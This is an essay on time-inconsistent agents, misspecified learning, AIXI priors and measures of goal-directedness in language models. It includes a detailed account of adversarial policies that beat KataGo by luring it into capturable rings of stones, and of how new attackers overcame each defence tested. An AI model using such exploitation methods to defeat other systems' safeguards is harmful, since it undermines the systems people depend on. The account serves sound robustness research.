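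Strotz introduced the idea of treating an agent's successive selves as players in a game, and this is now the standard approach to time inconsistency, according to *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026). It is harder for a machine to learn an equilibrium among these selves by trial and error. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes very limited progress for agents that act in continuous time.

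### What a slight inconsistency costs

An agent whose weights change only slightly can't lose much. Lattimore and Hutter measure the loss from the point of view of the agent's first self, as the gap between the value of its original plan and the value of what it ends up doing. They prove that

loss ≤ *ε* + *D*(1, *T*) + *D*(1, 2) + *D*(2, 3) + … + *D*(*T* − 1, *T*).

*D*(*j*, *k*) is the total difference between the agent's weights at steps *j* and *k*, counting only rewards that are still to come at both. *T* is the step by which the rest of the original plan is worth at most a small amount *ε* to the first self.

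For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the first self's weights start at 1 and shrink by a factor of 0.9 at each step. The total value can't exceed 10, and anything after the first hundred steps is worth less than 0.0003. If rounding errors make the weights at any two steps differ by at most 0.001 in total, the agent loses no more than about 0.1. Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the loss nearly reaches the bound, so the bound can't be much tighter in general.

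The bound guarantees nothing for the agent that never collects the reward, because that agent's weights differ by 1 from each step to the next, which is more than the reward it could have collected.

The bound does apply to an agent that discounts geometrically but stops planning at some depth, and Lattimore and Hutter conclude that stopping has little effect if the depth is large enough. If the system in Krueger's example discounted by just 0.1% a year, a reward a million years away would have practically no weight, so ignoring everything beyond that point would hardly matter. The system would be seriously inconsistent only if it cared about the millionth year almost as much as the current year, and not at all about the year after that.

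### Procrastination on task graphs

Some inconsistent agents finish their tasks but waste a great deal of effort. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) studied agents with present bias, which count the effort of their next action in full but multiply all later effort by a fraction *β*. They represent a task as a graph whose points are states of progress and whose arrows are actions, each requiring some effort. At every point, the agent finds the route to the goal that seems to require the least effort, takes one step along it, and then reconsiders.

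In their first example, *β* is 1/2 and there are three routes:

| Route | Costs of the three steps | True total | How it looks at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A and B | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 |
| Through C and D | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 |
| Through C and E | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 8 + 1 + 8 = 17 |

The agent goes to C, intending to continue through D. At C, the rest of the route appears to total 8 + 4 = 12 through D and 2 + 8 = 10 through E. The agent changes its mind and goes through E. Its whole route totals 26, when a total of 20 was possible.

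The waste can be far greater. Kleinberg and Oren adapted a story by the economist George Akerlof, who kept putting off sending a package. Suppose a job takes 1 unit of effort today, the effort needed grows by half every day, and waiting takes no effort. An agent with a *β* of 1/2 always sees doing the job tomorrow as a quarter less effort than doing it today, so it waits until the deadline. The job then takes about 58 units of effort if the deadline is ten days away, and more than 3,300 if it is twenty days away.

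Kleinberg and Oren proved that the waste can grow exponentially with the size of the task only if the graph contains a large structure of this kind. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) then confirmed their conjecture that this structure is the worst case. Present bias can therefore cause exponential waste only in tasks that let the agent put off the same job many times.

A present-biased agent may also give up halfway. Suppose a task has two steps, which take 1 and 4 units of effort, and finishing it brings a reward worth 7. If *β* is 1/2, the agent discounts the reward to 3.5. At the start, it also halves the effort of the second step, so the total looks like 1 + 2 = 3 and the agent takes the first step. It then faces 4 units of effort for a reward that still looks like 3.5, so it quits, having spent 1 unit of effort without getting the reward.

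Other agents can exploit an agent whose plans change. Akagi and Kurashima (2026), in *Delta Matters*, studied tasks in which an agent earns a reward if it reaches a target by a deadline. In their model, geometric discounters never abandon a task midway, but agents with enough present bias may. A manager can sometimes get more work out of such an agent by promising a reward for a target that the agent will never reach. Like the traveller who paid to go in circles, the agent gives something up and gets nothing in return. Akagi and Kurashima worry about the ethics of treating people this way.

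Present-biased agents can also benefit from having fewer options, which can never help a time-consistent agent. Kleinberg and Oren give the example of a student who has to complete two projects during a three-week course. She plans to do both in the last week, but when it arrives she finds this is too much work and drops out. If the teacher requires the first project by the end of the second week, she finishes the course. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is computationally hard, even for some simple graphs, to find the fewest options that a supervisor must add or remove to steer an agent through certain tasks.

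Self-awareness protects agents from the worst of these costs. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* that a self-aware agent's cost is at most 1/*β* times the lowest possible cost, or twice the lowest if *β* is 1/2. If the deadline for Akerlof's job is ten days away, a self-aware agent does the job on the first day. It knows that if it waits, it will wait again tomorrow and do the job the day after at a cost of 2.25, and even half of 2.25 is more than the cost of 1 for doing it now. The cost is also limited for an agent that overestimates its own bias, but an agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a naive agent.

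Kleinberg and colleagues found that the ranking reverses when agents collect rewards instead of incurring costs. Suppose a prize is worth 1 today and grows by half every day for ten days, and the agent gives a prize today twice the weight of a later one. Waiting until the end yields the most, about 58. A naive agent intends to wait but takes the prize a day early, when it is worth about 38. A self-aware agent foresees that it would do this. On the day before that, it would therefore take 26, which feels like 51, rather than wait for 38. It foresees this too, and the same reasoning repeats back to the first day, when it takes the 1.

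The self-aware agent has the same preferences as the naive one and more accurate beliefs, so it is more rational by one standard and no less rational by the others. But it earns far less. This is good evidence for Krueger's view that an agent's competence need not match its rationality, although the effect depends on the task, since self-awareness helps with Akerlof's job.

### Chess programs with a limited view

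Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, play a move, and then search again from the new position. Lattimore and Hutter count these programs as agents with a rolling horizon, but say that serious problems seem rare in practice. They suggest this is because most strategic games do not keep offering a better reward for waiting. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, although it could search only part of the way to the end of a game.

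A limited planning horizon can cause mistakes. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) described the horizon effect, in which a program chooses badly because of how the rule for ending its search interacts with the way it scores the positions it reaches. Suppose a program searches six half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn, and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. If giving up a rook would delay that loss to the eighth half-move, its search will show only the loss of the rook. The program therefore gives up the rook, and then loses the queen anyway.

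ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* describes a case from Berliner's doctoral thesis in which any human player can see that Black's pawns will capture a white bishop. An early program that looked only three half-moves ahead could miss this. Programmers later reduced the problem by letting the search continue in unsettled positions, such as the middle of an exchange of pieces. Human players also learned to exploit the limited search by slowly building advantages that became visible only beyond the program's search depth.

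In the horizon effect, a chess program keeps pushing a loss beyond the edge of its search, which looks like procrastination. The program still takes the rest of the game into account, because it scores the positions at that edge by how promising they are. If those scores were perfect, it could look one move ahead and never make a mistake. By contrast, the agent that never collects has exact information about what comes after its horizon but gives it no weight.

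Chess programs are therefore weaker evidence for Krueger than they first appear. Their goal of winning stays the same throughout the game, and they are limited by how much they can calculate. By Russell and Subramanian's standard of bounded optimality, stopping the search early may even be the best a program can do on a given machine.

Chess does contain a small version of the waiting problem. A program that finds a forced checkmate but scores all checkmates equally has no reason to deliver it now rather than on the next move, so it could keep delaying. Scoring quicker checkmates slightly higher solves this the same way geometric discounting does.

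### Experiments with inconsistent agents

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several kinds of discounting in a simulation. Their agent was a variant of AIXI that knows its environment perfectly, so false beliefs could not affect the results. At any step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or follow a path that gave nothing for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Over 200 steps, an agent that always followed the path received a total of 33,000, and one that always took the small reward received 792.

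Geometric discounters with a discount factor of 0.4 or less earned 792, and those with a factor of 0.6 or more earned 33,000. At 0.5 the agent switched between the two behaviours, probably because its search was not precise enough to find the better one. The researchers tested for inconsistency by checking whether an agent departed from the plan it had made one step earlier, and none of these agents did.

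Only one of the hyperbolic discounters departed from its plans, and Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating". At every step, it planned to take the small reward now and set out for the large one at the next step. It made this plan 200 times in a row and earned 792.

The procrastinator earned exactly as much reward as the consistent short-sighted agents. If the goal is total reward, they were all equally bad at it, and inconsistency did not make the procrastinator any less competent. However, the short-sighted agents got what they wanted, while the procrastinator kept failing to do what it had planned.

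Other hyperbolic discounters earned the full 33,000, the maximum possible, and are a better example for Krueger. Their way of discounting fails Lattimore and Hutter's test, so some environment would make them change their plans, but the only one Lamont and colleagues tested never did. This result doesn't show that the agents are reliable, because a reliable agent would have to do well across many environments.

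They also tested a rule that weights a reward at step *t* by 1/*t*^1.01, whatever the agent's age. Under this rule, an agent becomes more patient as it gets older. At step 1, it gives the next step about half the weight of the present one, but at step 100 it gives the two almost equal weight. Its plans are still stable, because it has always given steps 100 and 101 almost equal weight. The agent took the small reward for about the first 100 steps, gradually switched to the large one, and earned 15,412 in total. This time-consistent agent earned less than half as much as some agents with inconsistent discounting.

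In the hyperbolic results, the reported values of *κ* do not fit the paper's formula. A larger *κ* in the formula makes an agent less patient, yet Lamont and colleagues report short-sighted behaviour at low values, procrastination at 1.8 and far-sighted behaviour above that. With a *κ* of 1, the formula makes the delayed 1,000 worth more than 100 at the start, compared with 4 for the immediate reward, so the agent should have followed the path, but it took the 4. The paper describes the agents' behaviour clearly, but the settings it reports for that behaviour are unreliable.

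Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, tested a wider range of tasks by training pairs of agents on 50 Atari games. Both agents in each pair discounted hyperbolically. One measured every delay from the start of the game, which kept its plans stable. The other measured delays from the present, so its discounting restarted at every step. The time-consistent agent did better in 39 of the 50 games, with a median improvement of about 18% and an average improvement of about 40%. It also did considerably better than an inconsistent agent that had the same information about elapsed time.

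Moghimi and colleagues ran each game only three times per agent and trained the agents for a fifth of the usual number of frames. Greater patience might also explain some of the advantage. Under one common version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward at the second step of a game counts half as much as one at the first, but a reward at the eleventh counts 10/11 as much as one at the tenth. An agent that measures delays from the start of the game therefore becomes more patient during the game, while one that measures them from the current step stays as impatient as it was at the beginning.

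These results still give Shah some support, because they suggest that agents with unstable plans usually do worse in practice. But the inconsistent agents did learn to play, and in 11 of the games they did at least as well as the consistent ones.

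## Agents that can consider only some hypotheses

Krueger's first example of a competent but irrational agent was a learner that can consider only some hypotheses. He thought it could still be superhuman at its task. He then offered an agent with a million-year horizon as perhaps a better example, and he and Shah argued about horizons without ever working out how much harm a missing hypothesis does.

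The convergent rationality thesis predicts that such an agent would tend to widen the set of hypotheses it can consider. But suppose it doesn't, and the truth stays outside that set.

### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Because the update multiplies, a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the learner observes.

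Economists call this misspecified learning if the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses. It differs from other errors and biases, as *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) points out, because the agent does use data to form its beliefs. In 1966, Berk proved that such a learner's beliefs concentrate on whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, explain the measure of closeness, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the world produces each outcome *y* with probability *q*(*y*) and a hypothesis gives it probability *h*(*y*), the divergence is

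the sum over all outcomes of *q*(*y*) × log[*q*(*y*) / *h*(*y*)].

It is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right, and grows as the hypothesis gives lower probabilities to things that often happen.

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a coin is fair, but the learner can consider only the hypotheses that it lands heads 25%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the time. If a hypothesis gives heads a probability of *p*, one head and one tail together multiply its weight by *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.24 for the 60% hypothesis, 0.21 for the 30% hypothesis, and less for the other two. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the weight of the 60% hypothesis relative to the 30% hypothesis has grown by a factor of (0.24/0.21)^50, or about 790. A learner that began with equal probabilities is now more than 99.8% sure of the 60% hypothesis, which is false, and more flips will tend to make it more confident.

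A learner's beliefs may never settle if two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. If the true chance were 50% and the learner could consider only 25% and 75%, it would swing forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other.

How much does the false belief cost? Suppose that someone offers bets on this coin to the learner that believes in 60%:

| Bet | True average result | What the learner expects |
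|---|---|---|
| Win £2 on heads, lose £1 on tails | Gain of 50p | Gain of 80p |
| Win £2 on heads, lose £2.50 on tails | Loss of 25p | Gain of 20p |

The learner takes both bets. It is right to take the first, and someone who knew the coin was fair would take it too. The second bet differs from the first in only one payoff, but on average it loses the learner money.

A bet that wins *W* on heads and loses *L* on tails is worth taking if the chance of heads is greater than *L*/(*W* + *L*). This break-even point is 33% for the first bet and about 56% for the second. The learner chooses wrongly only if the break-even point lies between 50% and 60%. If the break-even points of its bets were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would choose correctly nine times out of ten. Krueger's agent could be highly competent in the same way, because a false belief does no harm unless a decision depends on the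 difference between it and the truth. But an opponent who knew what the learner believed would offer it only bets with break-even points between 50% and 60%.

The learner would also keep accepting the second bet. Over 1,000 rounds, it would expect to gain about £200 but would typically lose about £250. It would see about 500 heads where its favoured hypothesis predicts 600, a gap of more than six standard deviations. A statistician would reject the hypothesis, but Bayesian updating only compares the available hypotheses with each other, and the other three fit even worse. Esponda and Pouzo's agents never consider that their whole set of models might be wrong.

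### Mistakes that fit the evidence

The learner gets the same evidence from the coin whatever it bets. Usually, though, an agent's actions affect what it sees, which can make a mistake much harder to detect.

In 2016, Esponda and Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium to describe agents that can consider only some hypotheses. An agent is in such an equilibrium if its actions are best given its beliefs, and its beliefs include only those hypotheses, among the ones it can consider, that best fit the data its actions produce. They show that if the agent's behaviour settles on a single action, that action is an equilibrium.

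One of their examples is an overconfident worker, whose average output is

(ability + effort) × return on effort.

Suppose his ability is 2, the return is 3, and an effort of *e* lowers his payoff by *e*²/2. His best choice is an effort of 3, which produces an output of 15 and lowers his payoff by 4.5. But he is certain that his ability is 4, and he can learn only about the return. Given his beliefs, his best effort always equals his estimate of the return.

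At an effort of 3, he expects to produce (4 + 3) × 3 = 21 but produces only 15. He can't revise his belief about his ability, so he concludes that the return on effort is lower than he thought, and he works less. He ends up with an effort of 2 and a belief that the return is 2. His average output is then (2 + 2) × 3 = 12, which exactly matches the (4 + 2) × 2 = 12 he expects. After subtracting the cost of his effort, he gets 10 instead of the 10.5 he could have had.

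Unlike the coin learner, the worker could compare his average output with his predictions for years and find nothing wrong. To discover his error, he would have to try a different level of effort. If he made no effort, for instance, he would expect to produce 8 but would produce 6. But he has no reason to try this, because he believes his current level of effort is already the best choice.

Another of Esponda and Pouzo's agents, a monopolist, never settles on one price. She can charge 2 or 10, and on average sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. She should always charge 2, because that brings in 68 rather than 20. She assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but the lines she can consider don't include the right one. While she charges 2, the line that fits best predicts sales of 10 units at the higher price, for a revenue of 100, so she eventually raises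 the price. She then sells very little, and the lines that fit those sales predict more revenue at the low price, so she eventually lowers it again.

If the share of time she spends at each price settles down, she will charge 10 one time in 36. Her average revenue is then about 66.7, or 98% of the maximum. This supports Krueger, because the monopolist does nearly as well as possible even though she can't believe the truth and keeps returning to a price that has already failed. How much she loses depends on the numbers, and it would be easy to choose numbers that ruined her.

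### Superhuman programs and rings of stones

These economic agents exist only in theory. The closest thing to Krueger's agent that anyone has built may be a program that plays Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures a group by filling the last of them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches possible continuations before it plays. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but had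 no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary tricked a version of KataGo without search into passing too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick with a rule and trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary still won 97% of 1,000 games. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

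The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

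David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested an explanation in a comment on the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He thought the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a large ring of stones, the information would travel all the way round and the network would count the same liberties two or three times, so a group in danger would look safe. Wu estimated that this method would work in more than 99.9% of cases. He thought a correct method would be harder to learn and use more of the network's capacity, and that large rings were too rare in training to make it worthwhile. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right.

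On this account, KataGo, like the coin learner, has a wrong rule that nearly always leads to the right move. The adversary found positions where that rule fails.

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included a small fraction of games that start from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but with more training it won 47% of its games against an updated KataGo that searched 4,096 positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

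They trained new attackers against each defence, and each found a way to exploit rings:

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

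The defences helped. Against the December 2023 version, the attacker's win rate dropped to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to attackers it had trained against. But small changes to the ring or to the stones inside it, which make little difference to a human defender, were enough to beat it again. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking the stones it needs.

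Wu had blamed both the convolutional network and the shortage of rings in training, and the transformer result counts against the first of these. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. A program that plays only against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to exploit it.

By August 2026, the KataGo project had released its own transformer networks, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in its announcement, *Transformers are here*, that they play significantly better. Better play in ordinary games is weak evidence that the blind spot is gone, since KataGo was already superhuman when the first adversary beat it. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, because any single attack that doesn't change is easy to defend against.

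### Missing hypothesis or failure to learn

KataGo fits Krueger's description only loosely. His agent can't consider certain hypotheses at all, whereas KataGo's network was able to learn about rings, as its success against the original adversary showed. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity differed sharply in a few parts of one layer, and training on rings changed the same parts. The network could therefore represent something about rings, but ordinary training had not taught it to judge them correctly.

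The distinction matters less once training is over. KataGo doesn't learn during a match, so it will judge the next ring in the same way however many it has lost. The correct rule is in effect unavailable to the finished program. Krueger himself wrote at one point about an agent's "effective" hypothesis space, which seems to allow for cases like this.

Against the opponents it normally met, KataGo was what Krueger had in mind, a superhuman player that misunderstood part of the game. Shah could reply that KataGo is less competent than people thought, since it loses to a strategy that amateurs can beat. He is right if competence means winning against every possible opponent, but no Go player is competent by that standard. Professionals used KataGo as a training partner for several years without anyone publicly exploiting the weakness, which showed up in its results only after someone deliberately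 searched for it.

### Every hypothesis and a bad prior

Letting an agent consider more hypotheses doesn't guarantee competence either. AIXI, the ideal agent from the argument about horizons, considers every environment that a computer could simulate. It updates its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It is not computable, so no real machine could run it.

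AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can generate. A program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If the task is only to predict a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, so the choice makes little difference in the long run. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no such limit holds for AIXI.

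They construct what they call a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and any ordinary prior *M* over all the environments. Then imagine an environment *H* that behaves just as *M* predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives it no reward ever again once it does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The dogmatic prior combines the two in the proportions

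1 part *H* to *ε* parts *M*,

where *ε* is a small positive number. It still gives every environment some probability, so the agent's hypothesis space is as wide as before.

As long as the agent obeys the policy, *H* and *M* predict exactly the same observations, so nothing it sees can change their proportions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent disobeys, it gets 0 in *H* and at most 1 in *M*, so it expects at most

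*ε* / (1 + *ε*),

which is less than *ε*. It will therefore obey whenever it expects an average reward of more than *ε* from obeying. If *ε* is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, and it will sit still for any expected reward above 0.01.

Leike and Hutter consider a task where the agent has to predict bits, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. Leike and Hutter construct a second prior, for agents with a fixed lifetime, under which every possible policy looks equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a third prior that stops a computable variant of AIXI from taking any action.

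Like the overconfident worker, the dogmatic agent learns to predict the results of what it does but stays wrong about what would happen if it did something else. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a method such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as though it were true. But an agent that explores enough to escape any prior must sometimes do things that it considers very likely to be disastrous, and in some environments they will be disastrous.

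Nobody would choose the dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their priors unnatural, though they note that no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Even so, the example shows that an agent can have coherent preferences, consider every computable possibility and update correctly, yet achieve almost nothing. One could object that it is irrational to be 99% sure of hell without evidence. If so, sound belief formation needs a rule about which priors are reasonable, as well as a wide hypothesis space and correct updating.

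### Flaw or limit

If leaving out any hypothesis were irrational, every possible agent would be irrational. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, another paper by Esponda and Pouzo, observes that agents in complex environments naturally rely on simple models that are probably wrong. By the standard of bounded optimality, a narrow hypothesis space may even be the best that a given machine can handle. A restriction is therefore not irrational in itself. We also need to know how Krueger's agent responds when its hypotheses fail, which his description leaves out.

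The coin learner responds badly to its evidence, because it has grown more confident in a hypothesis that makes the 1,000 flips it has seen almost impossible. An agent with only four hypotheses could still notice that all four fit poorly and stop betting. The overconfident worker is easier to excuse because his predictions come true, although he could easily have tested his certainty about his own ability. Esponda and Pouzo note that real agents often know their models are only approximations, and economists have begun to study how such agents should guard against being wrong.

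KataGo's way of judging groups was reasonable given the games it had learned from, in which large rings hardly ever mattered. A human player who had lost ten games to the same trick would start watching for rings, even without understanding why they kept dying, but KataGo would judge them in the eleventh game just as it did in the first. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a program update itself while an opponent is learning to exploit it, which might let it adapt as the human does.

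## What measurements of language models show

Exposing KataGo's flaw took a specially trained opponent, even though everyone agrees on what counts as winning at Go. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are harder to judge because each request can give them a different goal. Researchers have recently published scores for the "goal-directedness", "coherence" and "incoherence" of AI systems, but the scores measure quite different things. A system may score high only because it is competent, and a low score may not show whether it has a goal.

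### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues based a numerical measure of goal-directedness on Dennett's intentional stance. In their main example, a mouse can tell whether some cheese is to its left or right, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer predicts the mouse's moves in two ways, first by guessing at random, which gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and then by assuming that the mouse wants cheese but may be good or bad at getting it. For the second prediction, the observer works out the most random behaviour that would produce each possible success rate, then picks the one that best fits the mouse's moves. Here, the best fit gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8.

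The mouse's score is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the goal-based prediction gave to its actual moves, minus the same average for random guessing:

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score reflects how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident.

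This measure handles the weak chess player better than Shah's definition, because it doesn't assume that a player with a goal makes the best moves. But the weak player would still score lower than a strong player who wanted to win no more than he did. In a simulated grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues made an agent take random actions more and more often, and its score fell towards zero. We can't tell from the score whether such an agent is clumsy or isn't trying.

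Shah's definition also concerns new situations, while this score covers only the situations an agent meets. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the lookup table would get the same score as the minimax player because they make the same moves. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a false goal can predict behaviour well until circumstances change.

They also warn against using the measure to score how strongly a language model pursues the goal of producing the text it writes. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score for pursuing its own output, for the same reason that Shah's twitching robot maximises some utility function. Researchers have to choose outcomes other than the system's own actions, and the score depends heavily on which outcomes they choose.

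### Using the skills one has

Shah himself later helped to design a measure that separates trying from succeeding. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

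Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, and the model's towers average 16 cm. If the model could have averaged 17 cm by using all its skill, it scores 0.5. If 16 cm was the best average its skill allowed, it scores 1. A weak chess player who tries his hardest would also score 1.

It is difficult to find out what a model could have done, so Everitt and colleagues used tasks that they could split into parts, and tested each part separately. In the tower task, the blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.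 The simulated builder's towers show what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully during the larger task as it did when estimating the height of one block.

In another task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it had to build those towers one move at a time, while 20% of its moves were replaced with random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The final task combined all of this with noisy measurements.

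Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, on tasks with three to five blocks. No model was fully goal-directed when it had to gather information, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the researchers couldn't rule it out. Every model measured blocks less often when the measurements were part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

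A model's score could be higher or lower than its competence would suggest. No model did the building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they performed about as well as their separate skills allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the others on the full task. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not come close to using its skills fully.

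Gemini 1.5 Pro identified the means but didn't take them, which may not be a failure of means-end reasoning. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. If a model's goals include brevity as well as tall towers, it may be right to stop measuring. Krueger and Shah disagree about the same issue.

The method also assumes that models use more of their skill on short tasks than on long ones. A model that used equally little of its skill on both would appear to have little skill and to be using all of it, so it would score 1. The study left out models that reason at length before they answer, because they often made up the environment's replies. Such models have since become standard, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

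### Right moves on the wrong map

An agent can also fail because it misunderstands its situation, like the person who poured petrol into her glass thinking it was gin. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model to try to distinguish such failures from a lack of goal-directedness. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on grids of different sizes, some open and some full of walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time.

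On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves were the best available, compared with 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task itself rather than looking up moves for grids it had memorized.

Arghal and colleagues found that when a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. They suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. If so, that association interfered with its pursuit of the goal in its instructions.

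The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to read the contents of each grid square from the model's internal activity. The probes identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly. They usually placed the model and its goal close to their true positions, but not exactly on them. The researchers then worked out the best moves on these reconstructed grids. On average across the conditions they tested, about 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

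Arghal and colleagues conclude that imperfect beliefs explain many apparent failures better than a lack of goal-directedness does. On this reading, the model reasons well from means to ends but has some false beliefs about where things are. The 58% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because in open space two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to its goal, so some wrong moves will fit a wrong map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed maps did (about 87% versus 83%).

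It isn't clear that the model uses these maps, either. When the researchers altered its internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. They did find traces of planning. Before the model began to reason, a probe could predict its next five moves exactly in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

### Whether there is anything to measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese. Nothing the mouse does can get it any cheese, so every route is equally good, and random wandering can't be distinguished from the best possible search. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives this mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so the score doesn't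 show that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

They also doubt that we can say precisely which goal a system has. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. These goals usually lead to the same behaviour, and we can always invent finer distinctions. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder. If it moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. The first mouse has to guess which, while the second is guessing about the first, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

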